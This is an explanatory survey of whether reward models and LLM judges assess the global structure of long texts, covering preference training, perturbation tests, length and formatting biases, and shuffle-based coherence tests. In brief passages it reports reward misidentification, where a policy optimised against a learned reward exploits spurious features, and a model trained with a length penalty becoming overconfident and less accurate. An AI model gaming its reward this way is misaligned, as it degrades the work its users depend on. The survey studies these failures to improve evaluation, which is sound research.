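# Do reward models and LLM judges assess the overall structure of long texts?

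## What learned judges are and what judging a whole text requires

A learned judge is a trained model whose output people use as a measure of text quality. Developers of language models rely on learned judges because human readers are slow and expensive, and a model in training produces far more text than they could score. Much of this text is now long, including research reports, stories, summaries of books, and extended arguments. The quality of a long text depends partly on its sentences and partly on how its parts fit together. It is hard to establish how much judges' scores respond to this fit, and even defining what evidence would settle the question takes some care.

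### Reward models and LLM judges

Developers train a reward model on preference data, which records which of two responses to the same prompt a reader liked better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) details the most common design, in which developers add a small scoring layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number. Such a classifier reward model would give a ten-page report a single score, such as 3.1, without writing any reasoning.

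Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two texts, and the sigmoid converts the difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives A about 73%, and a lead of three points gives it about 95%. The developers adjust the model to make the readers' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.05 if the chosen text leads by three points and about 3.05 if it trails by three.

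As Lambert points out, only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. The formula also has no term for the reason behind a preference, so a preference for A counts the same whether the reader chose it for its argument or for its bullet points.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score, compare or rank texts, often with a written explanation before the verdict. The prompt may include a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a reference (a trusted answer to compare against). One influential prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. The list omits organisation and internal consistency, although a model might treat a contradiction as a failure of accuracy.

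The two kinds overlap, because developers also use LLM judges to supply rewards. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), for instance, tests both "sequence classifiers" and "generative models" as types of reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) adds an implicit type, which has no scoring layer and derives the reward from the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text.

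Developers use the scores mainly to train other models. The writing model produces a text, the judge scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring texts more likely. A judge can also pick the best of several drafts from a model that is no longer being trained, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. Researchers use judges, mostly LLM judges, to rank models on benchmarks. A judge's errors can lead to the wrong draft being selected or a model being misranked, and during training they can change how the model writes.

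Judging also comes in three formats. Pointwise judging scores one text alone, pairwise judging compares two texts, and listwise judging ranks several. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, use all three on long documents. The formats can give conflicting results. According to *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a judge may give A a 5 and B a 4 and still fail to prefer A when it compares them directly. Pairwise judgments can also conflict with each other, because a judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier findings that pairwise comparison agrees better with people but is more biased toward verbosity and tone, while pointwise scoring is easier to fool with text designed to do so. Pointwise scores from LLM judges also often tie, as Huang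 and colleagues found with long responses.

A pairwise judge that receives an intact text and a copy with damaged structure can find the fault by comparing the two line by line. A pointwise judge has to find it from the damaged copy alone, which is closer to what an ordinary reader does.

### Local cues and global structure

Coherence is how well the parts of a text make sense together. In their textbook chapter *Discourse Coherence*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) distinguish local from global coherence. Nearby sentences are locally coherent when one gives a reason for the other, they are about the same people and things, or they share vocabulary. Global coherence concerns the structure of the whole text, such as the plot of a story, the claim and premises of a persuasive essay, or the sections of a scientific paper.

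A judge's score might depend on local cues or on global structure. A local cue is a feature that a reader can pick up from one passage, two adjacent passages, or the surface of the text, such as fluency, formatting, length or smooth transitions. Global structure covers the properties that depend on how distant parts of the text relate.

An invented example is a ten-page report to a town council on whether to close a bus route. Version A opens with an 8% fall in ridership over two years. Pages 2 to 8 present passenger counts, a survey and the alternatives, page 9 weighs the options and mentions the 8% fall again, and page 10 gives the recommendation to close the route. Version B has the same paragraphs with two changes. The recommendation is on page 2, where it relies on survey results the reader hasn't seen yet, and the word "fell" on page 9 is replaced with "rose". Both versions have the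 same formatting and length, and nearly every paragraph is as clear in B as in A. Someone who read the pages in random order, one a day, could hardly tell the two versions apart.

The early recommendation in version B is a fault of order and organisation because the paragraph relies on material the reader has not yet seen, with no indication that it comes later. An early recommendation is not always a fault, since many good reports open with one by convention.

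The reversed ridership figure is a fault of consistency between distant parts. In *A Novel Computational Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment*, Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023) use the linguist Tanya Reinhart's definition of consistency, which requires each sentence to be compatible with all the earlier ones, so that all of them could be true in a single world. They separate this from cohesion, which requires only that sentences be connected through shared references or connecting words. In one of their examples, a man is dead and has therefore decided to smoke a pipe. The sentences are connected but cannot both be true. Those sentences are neighbours, but compatibility with all the earlier sentences is a demanding condition in a long text. A report of 200 sentences has 199 pairs of neighbouring sentences and 19,900 pairs altogether.

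A conclusion can also lack support. The report might recommend closure because it would save money, but contain no information about costs. Its order could be sensible and its figures could all agree, but the conclusion still wouldn't follow. A judge can't quote a passage that shows this fault, because the problem is missing evidence, and confirming that it is missing means checking every page.

Local cues can capture little of this. Jurafsky and Martin describe a method from 1998 that represents each sentence as a vector and defines a text's coherence as the average similarity between adjacent sentences. Moving one block of sentences in the 200-sentence report changes at most three of the 199 terms in that average. Replacing "fell" with "rose" barely changes any term, and the missing costs do not enter the calculation. But shuffling all the sentences changes nearly every term, so the measure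 may well separate the original from the shuffled copy. A judge can therefore detect severe disorder without assessing global structure.

### A two-sided test

A judge assesses a global property only if its score falls when someone damages that property alone and stays steady when only the surface of the text changes. Researchers call these controlled edits perturbations.

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to automatic measures of text quality in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*. They wrote 34 edit templates for six text-generation tasks. Most of the templates damage a sentence or short text in one respect, for instance by jumbling the word order or swapping a name. Others, such as replacing a word with a synonym, should leave the quality unchanged. They also asked people how much they would lower their scores for each edit, and for several edits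 the 25 automatic measures did not match the human answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses both kinds of edit to test LLM judges. The verdict should flip when an edit changes the correct label, and stay the same when the text is only reformatted, paraphrased or changed in length.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. S is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the property in question, and R is the probability that it changes after an edit that alters the property. A judge that returns the same verdict for every text has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, yet averaging S and R gives each of them 0.5, so the two numbers have to be kept separate.

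They then measured both for seven LLM judges whose task was to decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With the judges set to a comparable level of steadiness, the verdict stayed the same after about 95% of the harmless edits (S = 0.945) but changed after only about a third of the edits that should have changed it (R = 0.319). A judge can therefore be very steady under surface changes and still miss most changes of substance. These were small edits to single claims, so the results give little direct evidence about long documents.

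The scheme needs some adjustments for long texts. R counts any change of verdict, but a damaged text should score lower, so the test should also check the direction of the change. A classifier reward model outputs a continuous score that almost any edit shifts slightly, so damage has to lower the score by more than harmless edits of similar size shift it. People should also confirm which edits are damaging, because if a language model decides, the test partly measures one model against another. Chen and colleagues used human annotators for this reason.

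The hardest condition is that the edit must damage only one property. Moving the recommendation to page 2 changes the organisation of the bus report, but it also breaks seams, the boundaries between adjacent passages. The paragraph that used to precede the recommendation may no longer lead into the next one, and "these survey results" may follow a sentence about timetables. If the score falls, the cause could be the misplaced recommendation or the broken seams. Reversing one word on page 9 is a cleaner edit, if page 9 still makes sense by itself.

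### Why agreement with readers is not enough

Researchers more often evaluate judges by how closely their scores agree with human ratings. Such agreement is desirable, but it does not replace the two-sided test, because careful writers tend to produce both good structure and good sentences. *Entropy and Graph Based Modelling of Document Coherence using Discourse Entities* (2015) treats local coherence as a prerequisite for global coherence, in which case some correlation between them is unavoidable.

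A judge that ignores structure could still agree closely with readers. Suppose readers' overall ratings are the sum of sentence quality and structure, which vary equally and correlate at 0.4. A judge that measured sentence quality perfectly and structure not at all would correlate with those ratings at √((1 + 0.4)/2), or about 0.84. If the two qualities were uncorrelated, the figure would still be about 0.71. Noise in real ratings would lower these correlations, but it would also lower the correlation for a judge that measured structure.

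Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, make the same point with an extreme case, in which a grammar checker looks like an excellent judge of quality because the test set holds only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense. They found a milder version in practice with DAE, a trained metric that scores whether a summary is faithful to its source article. When they compared 16 summarisation systems two at a time, DAE agreed with the human ranking on 80% of pairs, and a crude count of how much text each summary copied from the article agreed on 81%. Among the systems that were faithful but reworded the article, where copying is no longer a useful guide, agreement fell to around 40% for both. The 80% figure, though accurate, was therefore misleading about what DAE could detect.

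The problem persists in newer data. Chen and colleagues built predictors that use only the surface form of two responses, and these matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

However, Sai and colleagues found that human scores on different criteria correlate only moderately or weakly in most tasks, so readers do distinguish between qualities. A judge's agreement with human ratings of structure should therefore be better evidence that it assesses structure than its agreement with ratings of overall quality. But the texts in those tasks were mostly short, and an LLM judge asked for a separate structure score may not measure structure separately. Rubrics distinguish the criteria clearly enough; for example, the definitions collected in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) include fluency as the quality of individual sentences and coherence as the collective quality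 of all sentences. Still, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that LLM judges often conflate criteria, including fluency and relevance.

Educational researchers have seen this pattern in human examiners and call it halo, meaning that an examiner's overall impression affects every sub-score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined 12 LLM judges that scored 2,377 student essays and found no credible evidence that they show more halo than trained human raters. Scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the halo by half. A low coherence score from an LLM judge may therefore mean that the text is badly organised, or only that the judge gave it a low score overall.

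### How long is long?

Researchers use "long" for texts of very different sizes, from a few hundred words to whole books. Huang and colleagues include responses of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) to about 36,000 tokens. The documents that Chen, Dong and colleagues assembled average about 9,250 tokens, while most earlier benchmarks for judges use texts of a few hundred tokens. In Maimon and Tsarfaty's experiments, the texts in the two datasets of human coherence ratings average only about 150 tokens.

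Judging a long text is a different task from judging a short one. In a passage of 150 tokens, two contradictory statements are never more than a few sentences apart, and a judge can catch many faults from neighbouring sentences alone. In a novel, hundreds of pages may separate the two statements. A judge that passes the two-sided test on paragraphs may therefore fail it on a ten-page report, and is even more likely to fail it on a book.

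## Why a judge may rely on local cues: training data, length and position

Good structure and good sentences tend to occur together, which also affects how reward models learn. In most preference pairs, the better text is better in several ways, so a model can learn to predict readers' choices from only some of those qualities.

### What preference pairs leave open

Suppose a reward model scores a text by adding up two features. L is a local feature, such as how smoothly the sentences read, and G is a global one, such as whether the conclusion follows from the evidence:

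r = w_L · L + w_G · G

Suppose also that the better text in every training pair leads by one point on L and by one point on G, and that readers choose it 88% of the time. Its lead in reward is then w_L + w_G, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives 88% whenever that sum is 2. The data therefore fix the sum of the weights and nothing else. Three models that fit the training pairs equally well can behave very differently on other pairs:

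| w_L | w_G | L and G both favour A (training pairs) | Only G favours A | G favours A, L favours B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The percentages are the predicted probability that a reader prefers A. A model with all its weight on L can only guess when two texts differ only in G. More training pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, because each one constrains the same sum of the weights. Only pairs in which L and G don't vary together can separate the weights.

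Without such pairs, the weights depend on the training procedure. Gradient descent starting from zero changes each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two texts. If the model represents L on a larger scale, so that the better text leads by two points on L and one on G, training ends with weights of 0.8 for L and 0.4 for G. L then supplies 1.6 points of the two-point lead in total score, and the prediction for a pair that differs only in G falls to 60%. Models may well represent local features more strongly, since they can detect them from a few words, but this is an assumption.

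All of this shows only that a model could rely on local cues. Real reward models have far more than two weights, features in real data are not perfectly correlated, and the underlying language model has learned a lot about text before it is trained on any preference pairs.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that do well on held-out test data by using irrelevant features that correlate with the relevant ones, but produce bad behaviour when another model optimises them. Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so they share the correlation and can't expose the mistake. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that preference data don't determine a unique reward, however large the sample, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a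 relevant one.

### Length and formatting in short responses

In preference data, responses with certain surface features are chosen more often. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts in which the longer response was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair had list-style formatting, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time.

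These imbalances are mild, but ranking can amplify them. If a reward model's only input were which response was longer, and the longer one won 60% of the time in its training data, it would learn to score the longer response about 0.4 points higher. That modest lead accurately reflects the 60% win rate, but it would make the model rank the longer response first every time.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests how style affects a reward model's ability to prefer correct responses over faulty ones. It pairs correct and faulty responses and presents each in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). A comparison is "easy" if the correct response has the richer style, "normal" if the styles match, and "hard" if the faulty response has the richer style. These levels correspond to the last three columns of the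 table above, with style as L and correctness in place of G. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model at the time, was right on only 46.6% of hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing.

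The experiment by Wang and colleagues is close to a real version of the two-weight example. They trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the Skywork pairs, and it scored 87.6% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, 70.6% on normal ones and 42.4% on hard ones. They then estimated how each training pair affected these results, changed how much each pair counted, and retrained on the same pairs. Accuracy rose to 56.6% on hard comparisons, fell to 73.6% on easy ones and barely changed on normal ones, at 69.1%. If we treat these accuracies as probabilities from the two-weight formula, we can roughly estimate that the weight on style fell from about 1.1 to 0.4, while the weight on correctness stayed between 0.8 and 0.9. So models trained on the same pairs can rely on style to quite different degrees. However, Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench itself to decide how much each pair should count, so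 the size of the gain is weak evidence about results on other tests.

Careful curation and a capable base model seem able to remove most of a reward model's reliance on style, at least for the styles that RM-Bench varies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports training models on 26 million curated pairs. The best model, which also learned from discarded pairs with the labels flipped, scored 96.9% on normal comparisons and 93.5% on hard ones, but the smallest dropped from 78.0% to 54.8%. Crude filtering works less well. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that deleting all format-biased examples from the training data only partly reduced the bias and substantially lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

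Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can also create a bias against them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) asked five reward models to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to school mathematics problems. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model, based on the small language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this produced the opposite bias.

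Suppressing one cue may also cause training to favor another. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model with a penalty for length, its responses became shorter, but it also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy did not occur when they trained it without the penalty.

People share some of the models' surface preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature and found that models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. People also liked the structured versions, and the reward models' preferences on structure were fairly close to theirs. The reward models disagreed with people much more about vague responses and jargon, contradicting the human majority more than half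 the time. Across the five features studied, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's.

LLM judges learn from more varied data, and they differ more among themselves. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on 50 pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. The share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 0 means no preference. On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The judges also differed on length. When one response was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) favoured the longer one, while Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) slightly favoured the shorter one.

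*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) seems to contradict this. It tested 21 LLM judges, including all five of Soumik's, and found that the difference in length between two MT-Bench responses correlated with the verdict at less than 0.011 for every judge. However, Soumik held the content roughly constant, while ordinary responses differ in content as well as length, so a preference for padding could cancel out against other differences. The near-zero correlations are also a little hard to reconcile with the finding in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that surface form alone predicts most human votes on MT-Bench, since these judges mostly agree with those votes. Surface form includes more than length, which may explain this. Norman and colleagues used a single rubric and limit their conclusion to it. Overall, a general preference for longer text now seems weak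 or absent in many LLM judges, and a preference for formatting seems more common.

These studies are limited as evidence about whole texts because the responses are short, with averages of 25 to 720 tokens in RM-Bench, and because the faults that compete with style are mostly local too, like a wrong term or a wrong answer. The results show that judges can put too much weight on L, but they don't directly measure the weight on G.

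### Long-form RewardBench

Huang and colleagues' benchmark, Long-form RewardBench, tests judges on longer responses. Its five subtasks are open questions, questions answered from retrieved documents, chat, writing, and mathematical reasoning. A judge picks the better of two responses in the reasoning subtask and the best of four in the others, so guessing would score about 32% overall.

LLM judges supplied most of the benchmark's labels. For every subtask except reasoning, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them. The researchers then grouped one chosen response with three lower-scoring rejected ones, and kept the item only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also ranked the chosen response above all three. In the reasoning subtask, the chosen response is one with a correct solution. Outside reasoning, a judge scores highly by agreeing with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.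 If those two models rely on local cues, the benchmark will favour judges that do the same.

The chosen responses are also longer, averaging 3,208 tokens against 2,741 for the rejected ones. These averages understate the gap in the other categories, because reasoning responses are very long and the chosen and rejected ones are nearly equal in length. Chosen responses are 55% longer for questions with retrieved documents, 44% longer for open questions, and 33% longer for both chat and writing. Huang and colleagues argue that detail matters in long-form writing and that longer responses often contain more useful information. This is plausible, but the benchmark can't distinguish a judge that recognises useful detail from one that prefers longer responses.

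The best judge, a Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier with only 3 billion parameters, scores 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 (74.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (74.4%). Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models are much worse at judging long texts than general ones. Their figures don't clearly support this, since GPT-4.1 scores 72.3% and Claude Opus 4 scores 76.5% on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark of mostly shorter responses. The two benchmarks also differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of length.

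The benchmark's labels are based on GPT-4o's scores, which used criteria written for each prompt. Yet when GPT-4o picked the best of four long responses directly, using the benchmark's standard selection prompt, it chose the labelled one on only 46.5% to 59.6% of items, depending on the subtask. At least one of the two procedures must be a poor measure of quality.

In the reasoning subtask, most classifier reward models score around 70%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reaches 90.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, because an LLM judge can work through a solution before giving a verdict, while a classifier must rate the response in one pass. Written reasoning doesn't seem to be enough, though, because the other LLM judges in the main results score between 70.3% and 80.1%, and the best classifier scores 78.7%. Even a score of 90% would not show that a judge had followed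 the argument in a response, because the labels depend on correctness and the judge could solve the problem itself and compare the final answers.

LLM judges did far worse when they scored each response separately than when they chose one from the full set. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.6% to 40.8%, GPT-4.1 from 74.6% to 53.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 69.0% to 29.2%. Much of the drop comes from ties, since the benchmark counts an item as wrong if a rejected response gets the same score as the chosen one. This is how Claude 3.5 Sonnet could score 6.8% on questions with retrieved documents, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A tie doesn't prove that the judge missed the difference, because the scale may be too coarse to show it. But a training run that relies on separate scores gets no signal from a tie, whatever its cause.

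### Errors at different positions

Overall accuracy doesn't show which parts of a long response affect the score. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a small item in a long text and vary its position. They took 100 prompts and had Gemini 2.5 write responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of each response, and a true or harmless counterpart at the same place in the other copy, so that the judge couldn't find the fault just by noticing an interruption. The number of insertion points grew with length, from one in the shortest responses to eight in the longest. This gives 36 points per prompt and error type, and 7,200 pairs in all, which is consistent with one error per pair.

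They tested two judges, GPT-4o and a Skywork classifier from 2024. GPT-4o did well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally worse as length increased, and it missed more errors in the middle of a response than at the beginning or end. The classifier held up better as responses grew longer, but it was most accurate when the error was near the end. The procedure may partly explain why length affected the two judges differently. If GPT-4o compared both responses in one prompt, as it did in the benchmark's main results, it had to read twice as much text at once as the classifier, which scores one response at a time.

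Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier's pattern comes from its training data. Each training input begins with the instruction, which is the same for both responses, so the inputs differ only after it and the model may learn to attend mostly to the latter part. This would explain why a classifier neglects the instruction, but it doesn't directly explain why an error is harder to find at the start of the response than at the end, because both come after the instruction. Explaining that requires an extra assumption, which the experiments don't test. For example, the model may have learned to neglect the first portion of any input, or paired responses may tend to open alike and diverge later.

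The design of classifiers could instead explain the effect. The scoring layer computes the score from the internal state at the last token, which can draw on the whole text but may carry more information about nearby passages. Training a classifier on pairs whose responses differ only in their openings would test this directly. The sensitive region should move toward the beginning if training data cause the effect, and mostly stay where it is if the last-token design does. Position effects may also vary between classifiers. When Fein and colleagues gave reward models lists of answer options, the DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last option, while the newer models' preferences followed no single pattern.

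Huang and colleagues also tested whether judges of long texts need long training examples. They divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained reward models on each group. Generative models tended to do better after training on longer texts, while classifiers did about equally well whichever group they were trained on. Huang and colleagues take the classifiers' result as a sign that they generalise well to long responses. But one would also expect this result if classifiers relied mainly on local cues, which a model can learn just as well from short texts.

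A judge of whole texts must be able to notice an error wherever it occurs, so failing a needle test counts against it. Passing shows much less, because a judge could pass by reading each paragraph in isolation and subtracting a point for each false or harmful statement. Such a judge would not notice that the bus report from the previous section gave its recommendation before its evidence, or that the report had no information on costs. Tests that reorder a text test more directly whether a judge assesses structure, because they can change the organisation while leaving every sentence intact. Huang and colleagues ran the needle test on only two models, both from 2024, so its results may not hold for current judges.

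*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the position of a change affects LLM judges' scores. The researchers changed one sentence in a Wikipedia passage by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name. Seven LLM judges then compared the altered passage with the original and rated the similarity of meaning from 0 to 100. When the surrounding text was left intact, most judges' scores for early and late changes differed by about one point at most. Only GPT-4o and Gemma 4, an open model from Google, penalised early changes more, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than GPT-4o, showed almost no effect of position. Gemma 4's effect depended on the prompt. For inserted negations, it shrank from 6.0 points to 0.9 when the researchers removed the descriptions of score ranges.

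These passages had only 1 to 19 sentences, and the judges saw the original beside the altered copy, so they had little searching to do. They also rated similarity, not quality. The study therefore can't show whether newer judges would find an error deep inside a report, but it does suggest that the position effects in GPT-4o are not typical of LLM judges.

When Aksoy and colleagues surrounded the altered sentence with sentences from an unrelated article, the judges usually rated the two versions as more similar than when it had its original surroundings, by up to 9.7 points. The alteration was the same, so the ratings must have depended on how the sentence related to the text around it. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that a negated sentence can contradict its original surroundings but not unrelated ones. This result bears more directly on global structure because it is evidence that the judges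 are sensitive to relations between sentences, although in such short passages the relevant sentences may be neighbours.

Such a change also lowers the score less as the passage gets longer. In passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs a similarity of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. High ratings are reasonable in a similarity task, since nearly all the sentences match. Giving so little weight to one sentence would be a problem when judging quality, because a single reversed sentence can undermine a whole report's conclusion.

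### Long contexts

A judge may also have to read a long context, such as source documents or a conversation history, before it can assess a response. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this case, Long-RewardBench, which mainly varies the length of the context, up to 128,000 tokens, rather than the length of the response. The judge must decide which response the context supports better, so it has to connect passages that may be very far apart.

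In a preliminary experiment, Tang and colleagues gave four generative judges pairs of responses to questions about a document and to synthetic reasoning tasks. Most did well when the context was under 1,000 tokens, and one was right on nearly 100% of the document questions. At 4,000 tokens all four scored below 50%, and performance did not recover at greater lengths. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on the reasoning tasks at 128,000 tokens.

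Some of these figures measure something other than judgment. A judge that guessed between two responses would score about 50%, so a score of 0% points to some other failure. Tang and colleagues found that judges given long inputs often gave their verdicts in an invalid format, ignored the context, or wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts. An invalid verdict makes a judge useless in practice, but it doesn't show that the judge couldn't tell which response was better.

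The labels are another source of uncertainty. Tang and colleagues ranked the responses with automatic metrics suited to each task, such as ROUGE-L for summaries, which measures how much of a trusted answer's wording appears in the same order in the summary. Such metrics can miss global faults. The researchers calculate that random choice would average 37.5% on the full benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 40.9%. Their own training method raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 31.3% to 43.9%, a real improvement, but the new score is still close to chance. The low score from a model as strong as Gemini may reflect noisy labels as much as poor judging.

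LongRM thus gives some reason to expect that judges will struggle to relate distant passages, but a long context and a long response pose different problems. A judge uses source documents to check a response, but to assess a long report it must also check whether the report's parts fit together. LongJudgeBench, from Chen and colleagues, studies long responses directly, and its analysis of length belongs with the evidence on expert readers.

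## Texts reordered or damaged on purpose

Researchers usually test whether a model can assess coherence by shuffling the sentences of a text and asking the model which version is the original. A model can't pass this test by rating the sentences one at a time, but it can still use other shortcuts. Later tests try to prevent these by moving larger blocks of text or by making edits that can't be detected from any single sentence.

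### The shuffle test

Barzilay and Lapata introduced the shuffle test in 2008. For more than a decade, researchers trained models for this test, mostly on Wall Street Journal articles, and accuracy rose to about 93%. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large, a much larger language model than the earlier ones, on the same task. It reached 97.8% accuracy after less than ten minutes of training on one graphics processor.

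Laban and colleagues argued that the model had most likely learned to recognise shuffled text, which is a narrower skill than assessing coherence. A writer who organises an essay badly doesn't put the sentences in random order, so recognising random order may not help a model judge the essay. They also cited earlier work in which models that did better on the shuffle test did not necessarily rank machine-written summaries better.

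They proposed using the test only on models that had never trained on shuffled text. A language model such as GPT-2 gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to a score for the whole text:

log P(text) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log P(last word | all earlier words)

The medium-sized version of GPT-2 gave the original a higher score than the shuffled copy for more than 90% of the news articles, without any training on the task.

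Laban and colleagues then made the test harder by dividing each text into blocks of up to five consecutive sentences and shuffling the blocks, keeping the order within each block. GPT-2's average accuracy across news articles, US bills and Reddit stories fell from 94.5% with single sentences to 77.9% with blocks of five. People averaged about 95% and did almost as well with large blocks as with small ones, although they needed about 40% more time for blocks of three to five sentences.

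The contrast with people is less stark than these figures suggest, because people took the test only on news articles. On those articles, GPT-2 fell from 95.3% to 85.3%, while people scored 94% on blocks of five. Most of the drop in the overall average came from the Reddit stories. The human sample was also small, with 100 articles per block size, and some annotators had co-written the study.

### Broken seams and inverted pairs

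Moving larger blocks of text might be harder to detect because it breaks fewer transitions between paragraphs. A ten-paragraph essay has nine transitions. In a random shuffle, each has a 1 in 10 chance of staying intact, so 8.1 break on average. Swapping the essay's two halves, so that paragraphs 6 to 10 come before paragraphs 1 to 5, breaks only the transition between paragraphs 5 and 6.

The swap still does a lot of damage to the overall order. One way to measure this is the inversion share, the proportion of all pairs of paragraphs that are now in the wrong order:

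inversion share = reversed pairs / (n(n − 1)/2), where n is the number of paragraphs

A ten-paragraph essay has 45 pairs of paragraphs. Swapping its halves puts each of the last five paragraphs before each of the first five, which reverses 25 pairs, or 56%. A random shuffle reverses 50% on average, so by this measure the swapped essay is slightly more disordered than a typical shuffled one. But the swapped essay has only one place where adjacent paragraphs weren't consecutive in the original, while a typical shuffled essay has about eight. A judge that reads only adjacent paragraphs would easily recognise the shuffled essay but could miss the swapped one.

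The same calculation works for the block test. The second and third columns below give the expected values for a text of 20 sentences, the length to which Laban and colleagues cut longer documents. The other columns give the accuracies they measured.

| Block size | Seams broken | Inversion share | People, news | GPT-2, news | GPT-2, bills | GPT-2, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 97.5% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 89.5% |
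| 2 | 43% | 47% | 94.5% | 91.4% | 98.0% | 76.9% |
| 3 | 27% | 45% | 93.0% | 89.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% |
| 4 | 17% | 42% | 96.0% | 87.4% | 95.9% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 12% | 39% | 94.0% | 85.3% | 94.5% | 53.8% |

As the blocks grow, the share of broken seams falls to an eighth of its starting value, while the inversion share falls only from 50% to 39%. GPT-2's accuracy drops in all three kinds of text, as expected if it relied largely on seams. It drops very little on bills, perhaps because bills open with standard formulas and number their sections, so a few words can reveal the order.

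Swapping the halves of an essay leaves a similar clue, because the essay now opens mid-argument and a judge could detect this from the first paragraph alone. In a ten-paragraph essay, a tester can avoid this by keeping the first and last paragraphs in place and swapping paragraphs 2 to 5 with paragraphs 6 to 9. This breaks three transitions between paragraphs and reverses the order of 16 of the 45 pairs of paragraphs (36%). Swapping only paragraphs 5 and 6 also breaks three transitions but reverses just one pair (2%). A judge that responds only to broken transitions should lower its score by about the same amount for either edit, while one that follows the order of the whole essay should lower it more for the larger swap.

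Even this comparison is imperfect, because neighbouring paragraphs tend to have similar topics, so the new transitions may be smoother after the small swap. The inversion share also counts every reversed pair as equally harmful, though an essay may give independent reasons that could come in any order.

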